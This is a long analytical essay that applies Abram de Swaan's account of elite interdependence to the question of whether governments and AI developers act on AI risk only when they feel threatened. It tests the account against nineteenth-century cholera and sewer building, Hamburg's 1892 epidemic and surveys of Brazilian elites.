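# Do governments and AI developers act on AI risk only when they feel threatened themselves?

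## The claim and how it can be tested

AI risk is a loose name for the harms that artificial intelligence could cause, from fraud and cyberattacks to loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, hold most of the means of reducing it. Governments can pass binding rules and pay for research and inspection. Frontier developers decide what to train, how fast to work and when to release the result. A small number of senior officials, legislators, and heads of large firms and AI laboratories make these decisions. They belong to what sociologists call an elite, the small group that controls most of a society's political, material or symbolic resources.

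Elites often decline to pay to protect other people, but sometimes they pay a great deal. The sociologist Abram de Swaan proposed an explanation in *In Care of the State* (1988), a history of public health care, education and welfare in Western Europe and the United States. He argued that the well-off came to support public provision once the effects of poverty, such as contagious disease, reached their own lives. A later working paper, *Mutual Interdependence between Elites and the Poor*, states the idea more simply: the priority elites give to poverty reduction depends on how much they and the poor depend on one another.

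Applied to AI, the claim is that governments and AI developers make commitments that require sacrifices to reduce AI risk only when the people who run them believe that the danger could harm them too and that something can be done about it. No published study seems to have applied de Swaan's account to AI before, and the poverty researchers are not responsible for this application.

### De Swaan's three conditions

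The fullest short statement of the account comes from De Swaan, Manor and colleagues (2000), in *Elite Perceptions of the Poor*, a paper that laid the ground for field studies in Brazil, Mozambique, South Africa, Bangladesh, the Philippines and India. They use the term "social consciousness" for three beliefs that an elite may hold together:

1. Its members are aware of interdependence, the condition in which what happens to one group affects the welfare of another. In particular they see that poverty has external effects, that is, costs or benefits that fall on people who are not poor themselves.
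2. They accept that they bear some responsibility for the condition of the poor.
3. They believe that a workable remedy exists or could be made (an efficacy belief).

Awareness gives an elite a motive to act. An elite that sees no link between the slum and its own district has no reason of its own to act, even if it isn't cruel. Efficacy belief turns the motive into a plan, since people who fear an epidemic but think nothing can stop it will resign themselves to it or move away.

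A theory built on self-interest still needs responsibility because of the free-rider problem: each party gains from protection that others pay for, so each is tempted not to pay. A rich man who fears cholera and believes in sewers cannot build them alone, and he will benefit from them even if his neighbours pay the whole bill. De Swaan and colleagues observe that people who see the threat and trust the remedy may still be indifferent to the poor, or to what their peers are trying to do. Someone who thinks the matter is another person's job will wait for that person to act. De Swaan and colleagues add that elites most often overcome their mutual suspicion during tentative joint efforts that happen to succeed, and that even illusions and false expectations can start such an effort.

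Responsibility also involves both a factual claim, that the elite's actions or inaction affect the condition of the poor, and a moral judgement about that causal link. The two are easy to confuse. The head of an AI laboratory could accept that the firm's products add to a danger and still hold that only the state has a duty to deal with it.

The authors derive three attitudes from the three beliefs and expect to find them in interviews. Some members of the elite will be indifferent. Others will be concerned, because the poor threaten them or could be useful to them, but resigned, because they know of no effective remedy. The rest will be concerned and confident enough to join in collective action. The list omits people who feel threatened and believe in a remedy but do not regard the problem as theirs, although Reis (2010) found roughly this combination in *Poverty in the Eyes of Brazilian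 Elites*. The missing attitude may matter as much as the other three in the case of AI.

Elites can hold the beliefs in De Swaan's account to different degrees. James Manor studied the elites of an Indian city after illicit liquor had poisoned large numbers of slum dwellers, and judged that they partly held each one. The external effects can also be welcome, as when elites relieve poverty to get healthier workers, better soldiers or loyal voters. De Swaan's account is therefore wider than the claim about threats. A government that regulated AI purely because it expected to profit would fit the account but contradict the claim.

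### Own welfare, attention and priority

A self-interested threat is a danger that decision-makers believe could harm their own life, office, firm or state. A minister who fears dying in a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI feels a threat to life. A legislator who expects to lose their seat after an AI failure feels a threat to office. A chief executive may feel a threat to the firm if an accident would bring ruinous lawsuits, and a defence official may feel a threat to the state if a rival could use AI to disable the power grid. These interests can conflict, since slower AI development might make the chief executive's life safer but cost the firm money.

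Having four levels also makes the claim too easy to satisfy. Nearly every public decision affects somebody's office or firm, so an analyst who can choose the level afterwards will always find a threat. The analyst has to choose the level based on evidence of what the decision-makers had in mind.

The other half of the claim concerns what they do. Attention means speeches, meetings, statements and hearings about a problem, such as a parliamentary hearing on AI. Priority means money (such as a budget for inspectors), staff, binding rules or forgone gains. A similar distinction appears in the poverty research. De Swaan and colleagues set out six working hypotheses, five of which predict only how ready elites will be to *consider* an improvement, for instance that they will be readier the more acutely they see the poor as a threat. Only the sixth connects willingness with reforms that governments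 carry out, and it predicts just that such reforms are more likely when elites are willing.

An actor can also give AI risk only partial priority. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Signatories who accept auditors have made a commitment without giving up the gains from going fast.

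### Rival explanations

Scholars of international politics already have several other ways of explaining why governments act on AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviews theories that start from the interests of states, from norms and ideas, from the people who campaign to change those norms, and from private organisations that influence regulation. The rivals that matter most here are these:

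| Explanation | What moves the decision-makers | Pattern that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from voters | The next election | Action follows polls and election dates |
| Moral concern | A sense of duty to the people at risk | Costly action on harms that cannot reach the elite |
| Expert networks | Ideas that researchers and advisers bring into office | Action follows contact with experts, whatever the level of fear |
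| Imitation of peers | What similar governments or firms have just done | The same measure spreads among peers with very different exposure |
| Competition | Profit, market share or national advantage | Safeguards survive where they are cheap and lapse where they cost speed |

Some other explanations for action on AI risk overlap with the claim, because pressure from voters threatens a politician's office and competition threatens a firm or a state. If a legislator votes for an AI law because angry constituents demand it, the vote fits both the claim and the voter-pressure explanation, so we can't use it to decide between them. Competition is easier to separate because the danger is falling behind a rival rather than AI risk itself. A government with that fear has a reason to act on AI, but it is often a reason to speed up development.

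Hossain, Moore and colleagues (1999) argue in *Elites, Poverty, and Development* that economic interest does not tightly determine what elites think about poverty, and that a sense of obligation to fellow citizens can strongly motivate public action. Their example is Charles Booth, whose survey of London began to appear in 1889. Booth told well-off readers that about a third of the city lived below a poverty line, and that most of these people were hard-working and respectable, much like the readers themselves. Philanthropy grew, and within two decades the government had laid the foundations of the welfare state. The poor had been growing better off when Booth's work appeared, so worsening poverty does not explain why his readers changed their minds.

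The case is a weaker objection than it first looks, because Booth also appealed to fear. He used the London dock strike of 1889 to argue that poverty could lead to wider unrest, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that moral appeals are very powerful when they agree with self-interest. Their list of the beliefs that mobilise people who are not poor (that something ought to be done, that it may be in their interest, and that it can work) is nearly the same as de Swaan's. Hossain and colleagues disagree with de Swaan about which of these moves people to act, and a single case in which all of them were present cannot settle that.

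### What would count for and against the claim

The claim gains support if decision-makers feel threatened before they prioritize AI risk, if officials or firms that feel exposed commit more than similar ones that feel safe, and if commitments weaken once the danger seems to have passed. Timing alone is poor evidence because an alarming event frightens elites, angers voters and gives experts a hearing at about the same time. It is better to compare decision-makers who faced the same event but differed in how exposed they were.

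Evidence against the claim would be a commitment that required sacrifice, made by people who, on good evidence, did not feel threatened. One clear case would refute the word "only", and several would make the claim useless as a general rule. Cases in which an elite feels threatened, accepts responsibility, trusts a remedy and still does nothing would count less against the claim. De Swaan and colleagues write only that social consciousness "may well be a necessary condition" for intervention, and a necessary condition can be present without its result. Still, if such cases were common, we could predict little about what elites will do from what they fear.

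Both tests fail if they use the action itself as evidence of threat. If a strict law is taken as proof that ministers were frightened, it cannot also be cited as proof that frightened ministers pass laws, because the claim could then never be wrong. The poverty project guarded against this mistake by measuring perceptions separately from reforms. Its plan combined a content analysis of national newspapers from 1945 to 1996, long interviews with five to ten people in each of eleven elite groups per country, and observation of how rich and poor people behaved where they met.

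For AI, the nearest equivalents are interviews, testimony and internal documents that date from before the decision. Public speeches are weaker evidence because threat framing (presenting a problem to an audience as a danger to that audience) is a means of persuasion. An official who calls AI a threat to the nation may be frightened or may be asking for a larger budget. An outside estimate of the danger cannot show what the elite believed either. Booth's readers became concerned while poverty was easing, and an elite could also stay calm while a danger grew.

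### Why weak action on AI is a puzzle

A nineteenth-century merchant could hope to escape the slums by moving uphill. Nobody can move away from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so the elite's interest in preventing one ought to be plain. Economists have tried to put a figure on that interest. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who cares only about his own life and must divide his income between consumption now and spending that lowers the chance of extinction. At the best division,

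s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person. With a one percent risk and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. In Jones's fuller model, the best share is at least one percent of GDP a year in most cases, and the average is more than eight percent across simulations that vary the assumptions. Neither calculation gives any weight to future generations.

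*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for the probability that AI causes catastrophe, finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least a tenth of consumption every year even at computer scientist Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without considering the distant future.

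Jones's equation also shows why awareness and efficacy belief must go together. The factors multiply, so a person who believes either that there is no risk or that spending has no effect will rationally spend nothing. The exceptions in his results are similar cases, where low risk is combined with ineffective remedies. His value for η is a guess that "seems plausible" and is the least secure number in the calculation. The equation has no term for responsibility because a single representative person decides for everybody, so nobody can free-ride.

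If elites do little about AI risk, something needed for action must be missing, or something must weigh against it. They may simply not believe the risk is serious. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records five speakers who held that nuclear weapons, climate change and other known threats outweigh an AI takeover, and two who dismissed AI doom as speculation. Two others argued that if the danger is centuries off, action now will hardly affect it and later generations will be better placed to act. These numbers are small, and the speakers may not resemble ministers or chief executives, but anyone could use the same arguments.

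Even people who take the danger seriously may hold back because they doubt the remedies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong: the work might move to less scrupulous actors or into secret military programmes, some parties to a treaty might cheat, and hardware might keep improving, which would make progress sudden after the pause. An official who finds this list convincing has de Swaan's second attitude, concern with resignation.

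*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case that the gains from superintelligence could outweigh the risk of dying from it. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, a superintelligence that goes well might cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If launching it also has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the size of the gain, and falls to 33 percent if the gain is only 20 years. Bostrom also notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry, while people who are comfortable and secure have more reason to wait. A rich and elderly head of state has reasons both to hurry and to wait.

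The gains can also be more ordinary. According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), African governments concentrate on the material benefits they expect from AI, while its risks look diffuse and hard to turn into policy. But if an analyst can explain every failure to act by assuming that some benefit outweighed the fear, the claim becomes circular again and no evidence can count against it. Analysts therefore need independent evidence of expected gains, just as they do of threats.

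A developer can also race while fully believing the warnings. In Gan's model, each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. The contest for commercial leadership and this uncounted hazard to others both push the laboratories past the pace they would choose together. When full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule; when the chance is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. Because the order of removal matters, Gan also averages over both orders, which lowers the contest's share to 65 and 44 percent respectively. These results come from a calibrated model and do not measure what any laboratory head feels. They do show that, because of this free-rider problem, fear without coordination may change very little.

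The analogy with poverty is weakest here. De Swaan's elites had an interest in relieving the poverty that harmed them, whereas the heads of AI firms own and sell the source of the danger. The difference is one of degree, since the well-off also benefit from poverty. De Swaan and colleagues cite research on how a pool of poor workers holds down wages and disciplines those who have jobs, and on how the poor take unpleasant work and buy second-hand goods. But few nineteenth-century fortunes depended on making poverty grow as fast as possible, while a frontier developer's revenue depends on building more capable systems. Its leaders have to weigh any threat they feel against that revenue.

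## Cholera and public provision in nineteenth-century European cities

Cholera reached Europe from India in the early 1830s and returned several times before 1900. It could kill healthy people within hours, and doctors disagreed about how it spread. Over the same period, large cities in Western Europe and the United States built water mains and sewers at enormous expense, and these eventually served rich and poor alike. De Swaan (1989), in *Zorg en de staat*, the revised Dutch version of *In Care of the State*, uses cholera to illustrate how an elite comes to pay for everyone's protection. Other scholars dispute how much of the spending came from fear.

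### Threat, opportunity and compulsion

De Swaan's account begins long before cholera, in the medieval countryside, where property owners feared able-bodied beggars as bandits but also wanted them as farmhands and soldiers. A farmer risked an attack if he refused alms, but if he gave generously he soon had more beggars than he could feed. As states and markets grew, the well-off came to fear disorder, industrial unrest and disease, and they also came to want the poor as factory workers, customers and political supporters.

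In a hypothetical example of the free-rider problem, ten households live near a source of infection. Each can pay 100 towards cleaning it up, and each payment gives each of the ten households a benefit worth 30.

| Other households that pay | Result for a household that pays | Result for a household that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 | 0 |
| 3 | +20 | +90 |
| 9 | +200 | +270 |

A household that pays alone loses 70. If all ten pay, each pays 100 and receives 300, a gain of 200. Yet in every row a household is 70 better off if it keeps its money, so if all ten act on that calculation, none will pay and each will miss the gain of 200.

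De Swaan's history describes several ways out of this deadlock. Parish priests told farmers, often falsely, that their neighbours gave generously, and threatened misers with damnation and public disapproval. In the example, believing that the neighbours pay would not be enough to make a farmer pay, because he gains 70 by holding back however many of them do. The disapproval would have to hurt him by more than 70.

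Towns later overcame the same problem by mistake. Feeding vagrants attracted more of them, but driving them off left them to plunder the surrounding fields. Many towns built workhouses without waiting for others to do the same, because they wrongly expected the inmates' work to cover the costs. By the time they discovered the error, the workhouses existed, and weak central governments could keep them open with modest subsidies.

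Compulsion is more reliable. A government that can collect 100 from every household, or fine refusers more than 70, removes the temptation not to pay. De Swaan thinks trust and compulsion support each other, because people who trust most of their neighbours find it easier to coerce the few who refuse, and coercing those few makes everyone else less suspicious. He also explains why governments took over protection against some misfortunes even though insurance was available. Voluntary insurance can cover people's own bad luck, but it does little about the effects on others.

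### How the pipes reached the slums

According to de Swaan, the cholera wave of 1832 killed 18,000 people in England and as many in Paris alone. City dwellers with property also feared revolt, riot and crime, which de Swaan groups with contagion as the four horsemen of the urban apocalypse. At first the fear set people against each other. Some slum dwellers believed that the elite was poisoning them, and the rich blamed the disease on the vices of the poor.

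Panic did not produce lasting reform either. When cholera arrived, city governments swept the streets and emptied the filthiest lodging houses. According to de Swaan, they let these measures lapse after the 1832 epidemic and again after the one in 1849, and dissolved the health boards or took away their powers. Even after feeling threatened twice in twenty years, the elite did not pay for permanent protection.

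One obstacle to action was the lack of a remedy that educated people believed in. As long as they blamed disease on poverty and immorality in general, prevention seemed to require changing how the poor lived, which encouraged resignation. By about 1850 most doctors and officials favoured the miasma theory, which held that vapours from rotting waste and stagnant water caused disease. The theory was wrong, but it made prevention an engineering problem rather than a moral one. Edwin Chadwick, the English reformer, proposed pumping clean water into every house, flushing the waste out through separate sewers and spreading it on the fields as fertiliser.

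Many of the well-off had meanwhile simply moved house, a strategy de Swaan calls "individual isolationism" and considers dominant among nineteenth-century city dwellers. Their moves unintentionally brought together people with similar incomes in new suburbs. These residents wanted the same services and could pay for them, so free riders were rare. Builders there advertised water closets, which needed both running water and a sewer, and could make connection a condition of the lease or sale. Companies and councils borrowed money against the expected subscriptions and excluded anyone who did not pay. In the older districts, where connection cost more, landlords resisted, and their English opponents called them the "dirty party".

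Councils connected the remaining slums to the mains last, often by compulsion and at public expense. By then mains ran under most of the city, so extending them cost little. Statistics also showed that clean water and drainage improved health more than the optimists had expected. A coalition of engineers, health experts and administrators could use both facts to win subsidies for the districts that still endangered everyone else.

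This sequence fits the claim about threats less well than a short summary of de Swaan suggests. De Swaan concedes that preventing epidemics set the ideological tone of the work, but that its timing and course depended mainly on private demand. Comfortable families paid for most of the early network because they wanted taps and water closets. Fear of contagion better explains the last stage, when councils spent public money on people who could not pay. That stage is the most relevant to the claim, although it also cost little.

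### Hamburg's epidemic

Merchants ran Hamburg, a self-governing city within the German Empire. The standard history is Richard Evans's *Death in Hamburg* (1987). *Disease and the Marketplace*, Porter's review of the book, describes a ruling Senate that spent as little as it could on public services and relied on private enterprise to keep the city prosperous and quiet. Hamburg had sewers, built to an English engineer's proposal after a great fire in 1842, and a modern piped water supply. But the water came straight from the River Elbe, and unlike nearly every other major city, Hamburg had no proper sand filters.

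Hamburg had already had a warning in 1873, when cholera broke out there. Reformers then tried to improve the sewers and purify the incoming water, but they failed because of lack of money, political unwillingness and differences of opinion, according to *De cholera en het tekort van de sociologie* (de Vries, 1990).

In mid-August 1892, during a heatwave, people in Hamburg began to fall ill with vomiting and diarrhoea. The city's doctors privately feared cholera but spoke of isolated cases. Admitting the truth would have meant quarantine, a trade embargo and possibly financial ruin. Porter judges that thousands would have lived if the Senate had told people early on to boil their drinking water, as bacteriologists recommended. Instead, the water mains spread the disease faster and further than before. Porter gives a round figure of ten thousand dead, while the New York Review of Books, in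 its own review of Evans, reports 17,000 cases and 8,600 deaths. Despite the silence, trade stood still for ten weeks, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Cholera Epidemic in Hamburg (1892)*.

The neighbouring towns provided an unusually clear comparison. Altona adjoined Hamburg so closely that a London medical officer, whom Cosgrove (1910), in *History of Sanitation*, quotes at length, called the two practically one city. Altona filtered its water. The book gives these figures for the epidemic:

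| Town | Population | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 640,000 | 8,605 | 134.4 |
| Altona | 143,000 | 328 | 23.0 |
| Wandsbek | 20,000 | 43 | 22.0 |

Hamburg's death rate was almost six times Altona's. Cleaner river water cannot explain the gap, because investigators found cholera germs both in the Elbe just below the outlet of Hamburg's main sewer and in one of the basins where Altona held its water before filtering it. The publisher of *History of Sanitation* made sanitary ware, so it had a commercial reason to praise sanitation, but the book's death toll for Hamburg agrees with the figure in the review of Evans. Altona was not completely safe. It had an outbreak in January 1893, according to a London medical officer's report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*.

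Cholera hit the urban poor hardest, according to *Blue Funk and Yellow Peril*, a public lecture on the history of the disease (Evans, 2013). A Hamburg senator therefore had less reason to fear for his life than a dock worker, although the shared, infected water supply must have made living in a wealthy district less of a protection than usual.

### Fear, proof or pressure from Berlin

Before August 1892 Hamburg's rulers felt little threat from cholera, which they regarded as a thing of the past, and they were proud of their water. Their inaction in those years fits the claim that governments act only when they feel threatened. Once people began to die, the epidemic threatened both life and trade. The threat to life was a reason to fight it, but for some crucial days the rulers hid it to protect trade.

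Filters were in ordinary use elsewhere, but better knowledge did not settle the matter in Hamburg. The city's medical authorities followed Max von Pettenkofer, a German hygienist who blamed cholera on local soil, groundwater and weather, and they rejected the new science of bacteriology. Many of them did not believe the cholera bacillus existed, although Robert Koch had identified it in 1884. Pettenkofer's ideas could also support action. De Vries describes how New York's board of health drew on them in 1866, when it sent teams to disinfect houses and burn the bedding of the sick, and the city suffered less than other American cities. People in Hamburg dwelt on the practical difficulties instead.

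Porter reports that Evans explains this by the social roots of medical ideas. A theory that left prevention largely to prudent individuals suited a city of free traders. Evans does not accuse the doctors of crude self-interest, but his explanation still complicates de Swaan's conditions. If an elite can come to doubt a remedy because it would be expensive or hamper trade, then the elite's belief about whether the remedy works is partly a product of its interests, and an analyst cannot treat that belief as an independent cause.

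Outside pressure most convincingly explains the measures of 1892. The imperial government in Berlin sent Koch to Hamburg, where he identified the bacillus in the drinking water and publicly shamed the city. In the riverside slums he remarked, "I forget that I am in Europe." Officials tested and disinfected the water, isolated patients and sealed the city off from the rest of Germany. De Vries stresses that the scientific basis for Koch's view was still weak and that many scientists doubted it. State backing allowed Koch to prevail over Pettenkofer's followers and over merchants who were losing money.

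Compulsion also played a large part in the political reforms. Porter writes that Hamburg's governing class had to accept more central control and a less exclusive political system, and did so grudgingly. The bacteriological explanation also gave critics grounds to blame the city's politicians, whose poor water supply now seemed more at fault than the habits of slum dwellers. The epidemic thus threatened the rulers' offices as well as their trade. Over the following decades, Germany developed new national institutions to control infectious disease, laws written in bacteriological terms, and standards for food and water.

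Hamburg's inaction in 1873 supports this reading. The city had cholera then too, but Koch was not there, Berlin did not intervene, and the plans for cleaner water came to nothing. The comparison is imperfect, because bacteriology also arrived between 1873 and 1892. Still, Berlin's fear may have mattered more in 1892 than Hamburg's. An infected port endangered the country around it, so Hamburg was like the household that will not pay, and the empire was like the authority that makes it pay.

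De Vries uses the history of cholera to make a broader objection, that de Swaan interprets events in light of their outcome. In 1832 nobody concluded from cholera that the city needed new collective works, and respectable people were not sure that they were in danger. When reports reached New York that cholera in Montreal was killing people of respectable habits, New Yorkers doubted the correspondent. De Vries also complains that de Swaan never specifies the conditions under which collective provision will fail to appear.

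In his reply, *Stobben rooien II*, de Swaan (1990) notes that Glasgow began its sewers in 1850 and had almost finished by 1890. Boston built its own between 1850 and 1870, and by 1890 only 26 American cities with more than 10,000 people had no sewers at all. Most of this work came before bacteriology could have influenced it, and de Swaan treats Hamburg as an exception that had ignored every warning. He is right about the timing. His answer on the missing conditions is weaker, because he says only that tracing every path that led nowhere would take a whole school of researchers. Without such research, his theory is better at explaining why cities eventually built sewers than at predicting when a particular city would.

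### Moving away and the vote

The rich could also protect themselves by leaving, which ought to have weakened their interest in other people's drains. Suppose the ten households all move to a healthier district, so that each contribution to cleaning up the old one is now worth only 8 to each of them. Even if all ten pay, each gets back 80 for its 100, so none of them wants the scheme. De Swaan answers that moving reduced the danger but didn't end it, because people still crossed the city to work and trade, and that the cost of protection later fell. If existing mains cut the cost from 100 to 40, the scheme is worthwhile again because each household gets back 80 for its 40.

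*De Rotterdamse zorg om de cholera in 1866 en 1867* (Visscher 1998) found almost no influential collective action during Rotterdam's cholera epidemics of those years. Few members of the upper class caught the disease, and most of the lower classes felt threatened by the council's tentative hygienic measures. The city had financial motives for the measures it did take, such as redistributing drinking water. This weakens de Swaan's argument, which used the Dutch struggle against cholera as a leading example. It is less damaging to the claim that elites act when they feel threatened, since Rotterdam's elite mostly escaped the disease and did little about it.

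Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue instead, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, that much of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate because it would produce better public services. In their model, politicians can win votes with favours to particular people or with public goods such as sewers. Suppose a £1,000 budget could fund a sewer worth £5 to each voter. With 100 voters, a politician can offer a bare majority almost £20 each in favours, so favours win more votes than the sewer. With 1,000 voters, the same budget provides only about £2 for each member of a majority, so the sewer wins more votes. Members of the old elite who had received no favours therefore gain from extending the vote, and when they are the majority of the elite, they will vote for it even if the people without votes pose no threat.

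British spending broadly fits this account. The local share of government spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved, drained roads. Local authorities asked the central government for £11 million in subsidised loans for sanitary work between 1848 and 1870, and for £84 million between 1871 and 1897. But poor relief fell from a peak of 2 percent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the century. An elite trying mainly to buy off a revolution would have had more reason to give money to the poor.

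Lizzeri and Persico's argument does not depend on the threat of revolution, though they accept that it may have helped. The threat of disease still matters in their account, because epidemics in crowded cities endangered middle-class voters as well as the poor and so made sewers more valuable. They quote the statistician William Farr, who warned in 1838 that epidemics from London's East End travelled west and killed people there. Townspeople may therefore have used the vote to get sewers they wanted partly out of fear of disease.

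Later extensions of the vote had a different effect. *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (Chapman, 2024) studies 150 towns in England and Wales between 1867 and 1900. Their councils could not legally provide education or welfare, and sanitation was by far the largest part of their spending on public goods. Spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, peaked when about half of adult men could vote, and then fell by up to a quarter of the median level as the vote spread further. Taxes and spending also grew more slowly in towns where national reforms of 1869 to 1878 gave poor residents the vote than in other towns. Chapman attributes this to very poor households needing the money for things such as food.

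He concludes that demand for more spending, whether from the middle class or the poor, cannot explain why the vote spread, which contradicts Lizzeri and Persico. His data begin more than thirty years after the municipal reform of 1835, so they provide little evidence about the first extensions of the vote. But they make it hard to argue that the votes of the poor led to the sewers.

The makeup of the elite also mattered. In *Elite Structure and the Provision of Health-Promoting Public Goods*, Krieger (2020) assembled biographies of more than 5,000 Prussian politicians and used differences in soil to estimate the effect of landowners' power. Krieger found that public health provision tended to be better where elites without land had more influence, though Hamburg's merchants were an exception.

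Organised workers have a better claim to credit for social insurance than for sewers. Many workers had joined small mutual funds that paid them when they fell ill, but these funds tended to exclude the people at greatest risk. According to de Swaan, large employers, moderate labour leaders and energetic officials then backed compulsory national insurance over the opposition of small business owners. He counts the unions as part of this coalition, but says the well-off also feared them because they seemed to threaten industrial peace and public order. An employer who supported insurance to prevent strikes was responding to a threat to his firm that workers had created by organising, so here fear and workers' power are parts of the same explanation.

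## Brazilian elites who feared the effects of poverty

De Swaan's account seemed like it should apply to Brazil in the early 1990s. The country had returned to democracy after two decades of military rule, it was among the most unequal in the world, and wealthy people in its violent cities had clear reasons to want less poverty. The sociologist Elisa Reis studied whether Brazil's elites held the beliefs that de Swaan attributes to European elites, and whether those beliefs made them willing to act.

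### Reis's survey and interviews

In *Percepções da elite sobre pobreza e desigualdade*, Reis (2000) describes a survey of 320 people that she carried out in 1993 and 1994. She drew them at random from federal deputies and senators, top federal officials, chief executives of the 300 largest firms, and presidents of the larger trade unions. Choosing people by post means a researcher doesn't have to guess who has influence. The sample happened to contain no women.

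When Reis asked for the main obstacle to democracy in Brazil, 24 percent named the population's low level of education and 23 percent named poverty and inequality. Nobody named military intervention. Inflation topped the list of national problems, but education and health, poverty, and income distribution together drew 38.5 percent of the answers. Some of the other results, which Reis breaks down by group, are these (in percent):

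| Answer | All | Legislators | Officials | Business leaders | Union leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect of poverty in large cities: violence, crime or insecurity | 51.6 | 64.1 | 49.4 | 44.8 | 55.9 |
| Main national goal: less poverty and inequality | 17.6 | 25.9 | 19.1 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Main national goal: a smaller state | 18.2 | 22.2 | 13.5 | 33.0 | 3.7 |
| Best remedy for inequality: land reform | 31.1 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 6.8 | 53.8 |
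| Best remedy for inequality: more progressive income tax, or a wealth tax | 12.1 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Why social policies fail: bad planning or execution | 29.3 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 16.0 |
| Why social policies fail: lack of political will | 18.8 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 14.1 | 23.5 |

The question about large cities did not cover whether respondents feared for themselves, and some may have been thinking of murders in the slums. In Reis's later interviews, however, interviewees spoke readily of threats to themselves and their property, which makes it more likely that the respondents had their own safety in mind.

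Respondents also thought remedies existed. About 86 percent judged free basic education both desirable and viable, and 80 percent said the same of housing programmes. Only 4.5 percent blamed the failure of social policies on a lack of money. Legislators and senior officials often blamed bad planning and weak political will, although they are responsible for both.

This confidence had limits. Reis argues that elites liked education because it promised the poor a better life at no direct cost to anyone else. Few respondents ranked taxing the better-off as the top priority. The popularity of land reform is more surprising, since fear of it had helped to justify the military coup of the 1960s. The interviews showed that elites favored it because they hoped it would send the poor back to the countryside, though many poor city dwellers had never lived there and rural poverty was worse.

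Reis interviewed at length 80 members of the elite in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Ceará and Bahia. She added clergy, intellectuals, opinion makers and senior military officers to the original groups, and deliberately included women. When she asked who should pay for better schools, they always said the government. When she asked whether they would pay more tax for it, they said, "Of course not, we already pay too many taxes." They thought the state lacked political will, and even senior officials and politicians talked about the state as something above them that they had no part in.

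Nearly all of them had helped poor people, but only individuals or families they knew personally, usually ones who seemed eager to get ahead. Reis concludes that Brazilian elites had two of de Swaan's three beliefs but lacked the third, a sense of responsibility, at least towards strangers.

### What the missing belief does to the claim

In Reis's reading, feeling threatened and believing that something could be done were not enough to make these elites commit themselves to paying. This doesn't test whether governments and AI developers act only when they feel threatened, but anyone predicting whether a frightened legislature will act also needs to know whether its members think acting is their responsibility.

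Reis's evidence that a sense of responsibility was the missing condition is only suggestive. She studied an elite that was doing little, so she could not show that one with a greater sense of responsibility would have done more. Blaming the state is also ambiguous. De Swaan's European elites also handed poverty relief to the state, because it could force free riders to pay. An elite that says "the government should do it" may be shirking or may understand the free-rider problem. Its willingness to pay the taxes is a better guide, and the interviewees were clear about theirs.

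Reis tentatively attributes the lack of this belief to history. The European elites who introduced welfare policies had also helped to build their nation-states, whereas in Brazil colonial authorities set up the state and a sense of nationhood developed much later.

### Private protection

Another explanation is that Brazilian elites could protect themselves individually. Reis stresses that European elites turned to collective solutions only when individual protection failed, as it did against cholera. Brazilian elites feared robbery and assault. They did not mention contagious disease in the interviews, and they did not expect a revolt. *"Brazilian People" in the Eyes of Elites* (Moraes Silva and López, 2015) quotes a former top official as saying that the poor "will never do the revolution" because they are disorganised. In the survey, about 10 percent named social conflict or a threat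 to democratic stability as the worst effect of urban poverty, while 52 percent named crime.

Rich people can buy a good deal of protection from crime. Interviewees in López, Moraes Silva and colleagues (2020), *Economic and cultural determinants of elite attitudes toward redistribution*, mentioned bulletproof cars, gated communities and security staff. One business leader walked the streets when he stayed at his apartment in New York, but in São Paulo he walked only on a treadmill. Hiring a guard weakens a household's interest in a public solution, much as moving to a healthier district did in the nineteenth century. Still, these interviewees complained that living behind walls was no way to enjoy their wealth, so private protection had not removed their interest in a public solution.

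Brazil's past supports this explanation. *Interdependência entre as elites e os pobres em contextos de alta desigualdade* (Lopez, 2019) recounts Hochmann's argument about the sanitary movement of the early twentieth century. Elites then saw infectious disease as a strong tie between themselves and the poor, and they built up public health care even though the state's ideology opposed intervention. In the same country, crime led elites to build walls instead. The sanitary movement is also hard to reconcile with Reis's historical explanation, because those elites had the same colonial past and still acted.

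Many other things changed in Brazil between the two periods, and none of these studies measured whether people with more guards gave less support to public programmes. If the explanation is right, we should expect elites to do least about dangers they can pay to avoid. A bank can strengthen its own defences against AI-enabled fraud, but it can't buy private protection against a general loss of control over AI.

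### Elites in other unequal countries

De Swaan and colleagues chose countries that differed in poverty and inequality because they expected both to shape elites' perceptions. Reis and Moore's *Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality* (2005), the comparative volume that grew out of the project, covers Brazil, Bangladesh, the Philippines, South Africa and Haiti.

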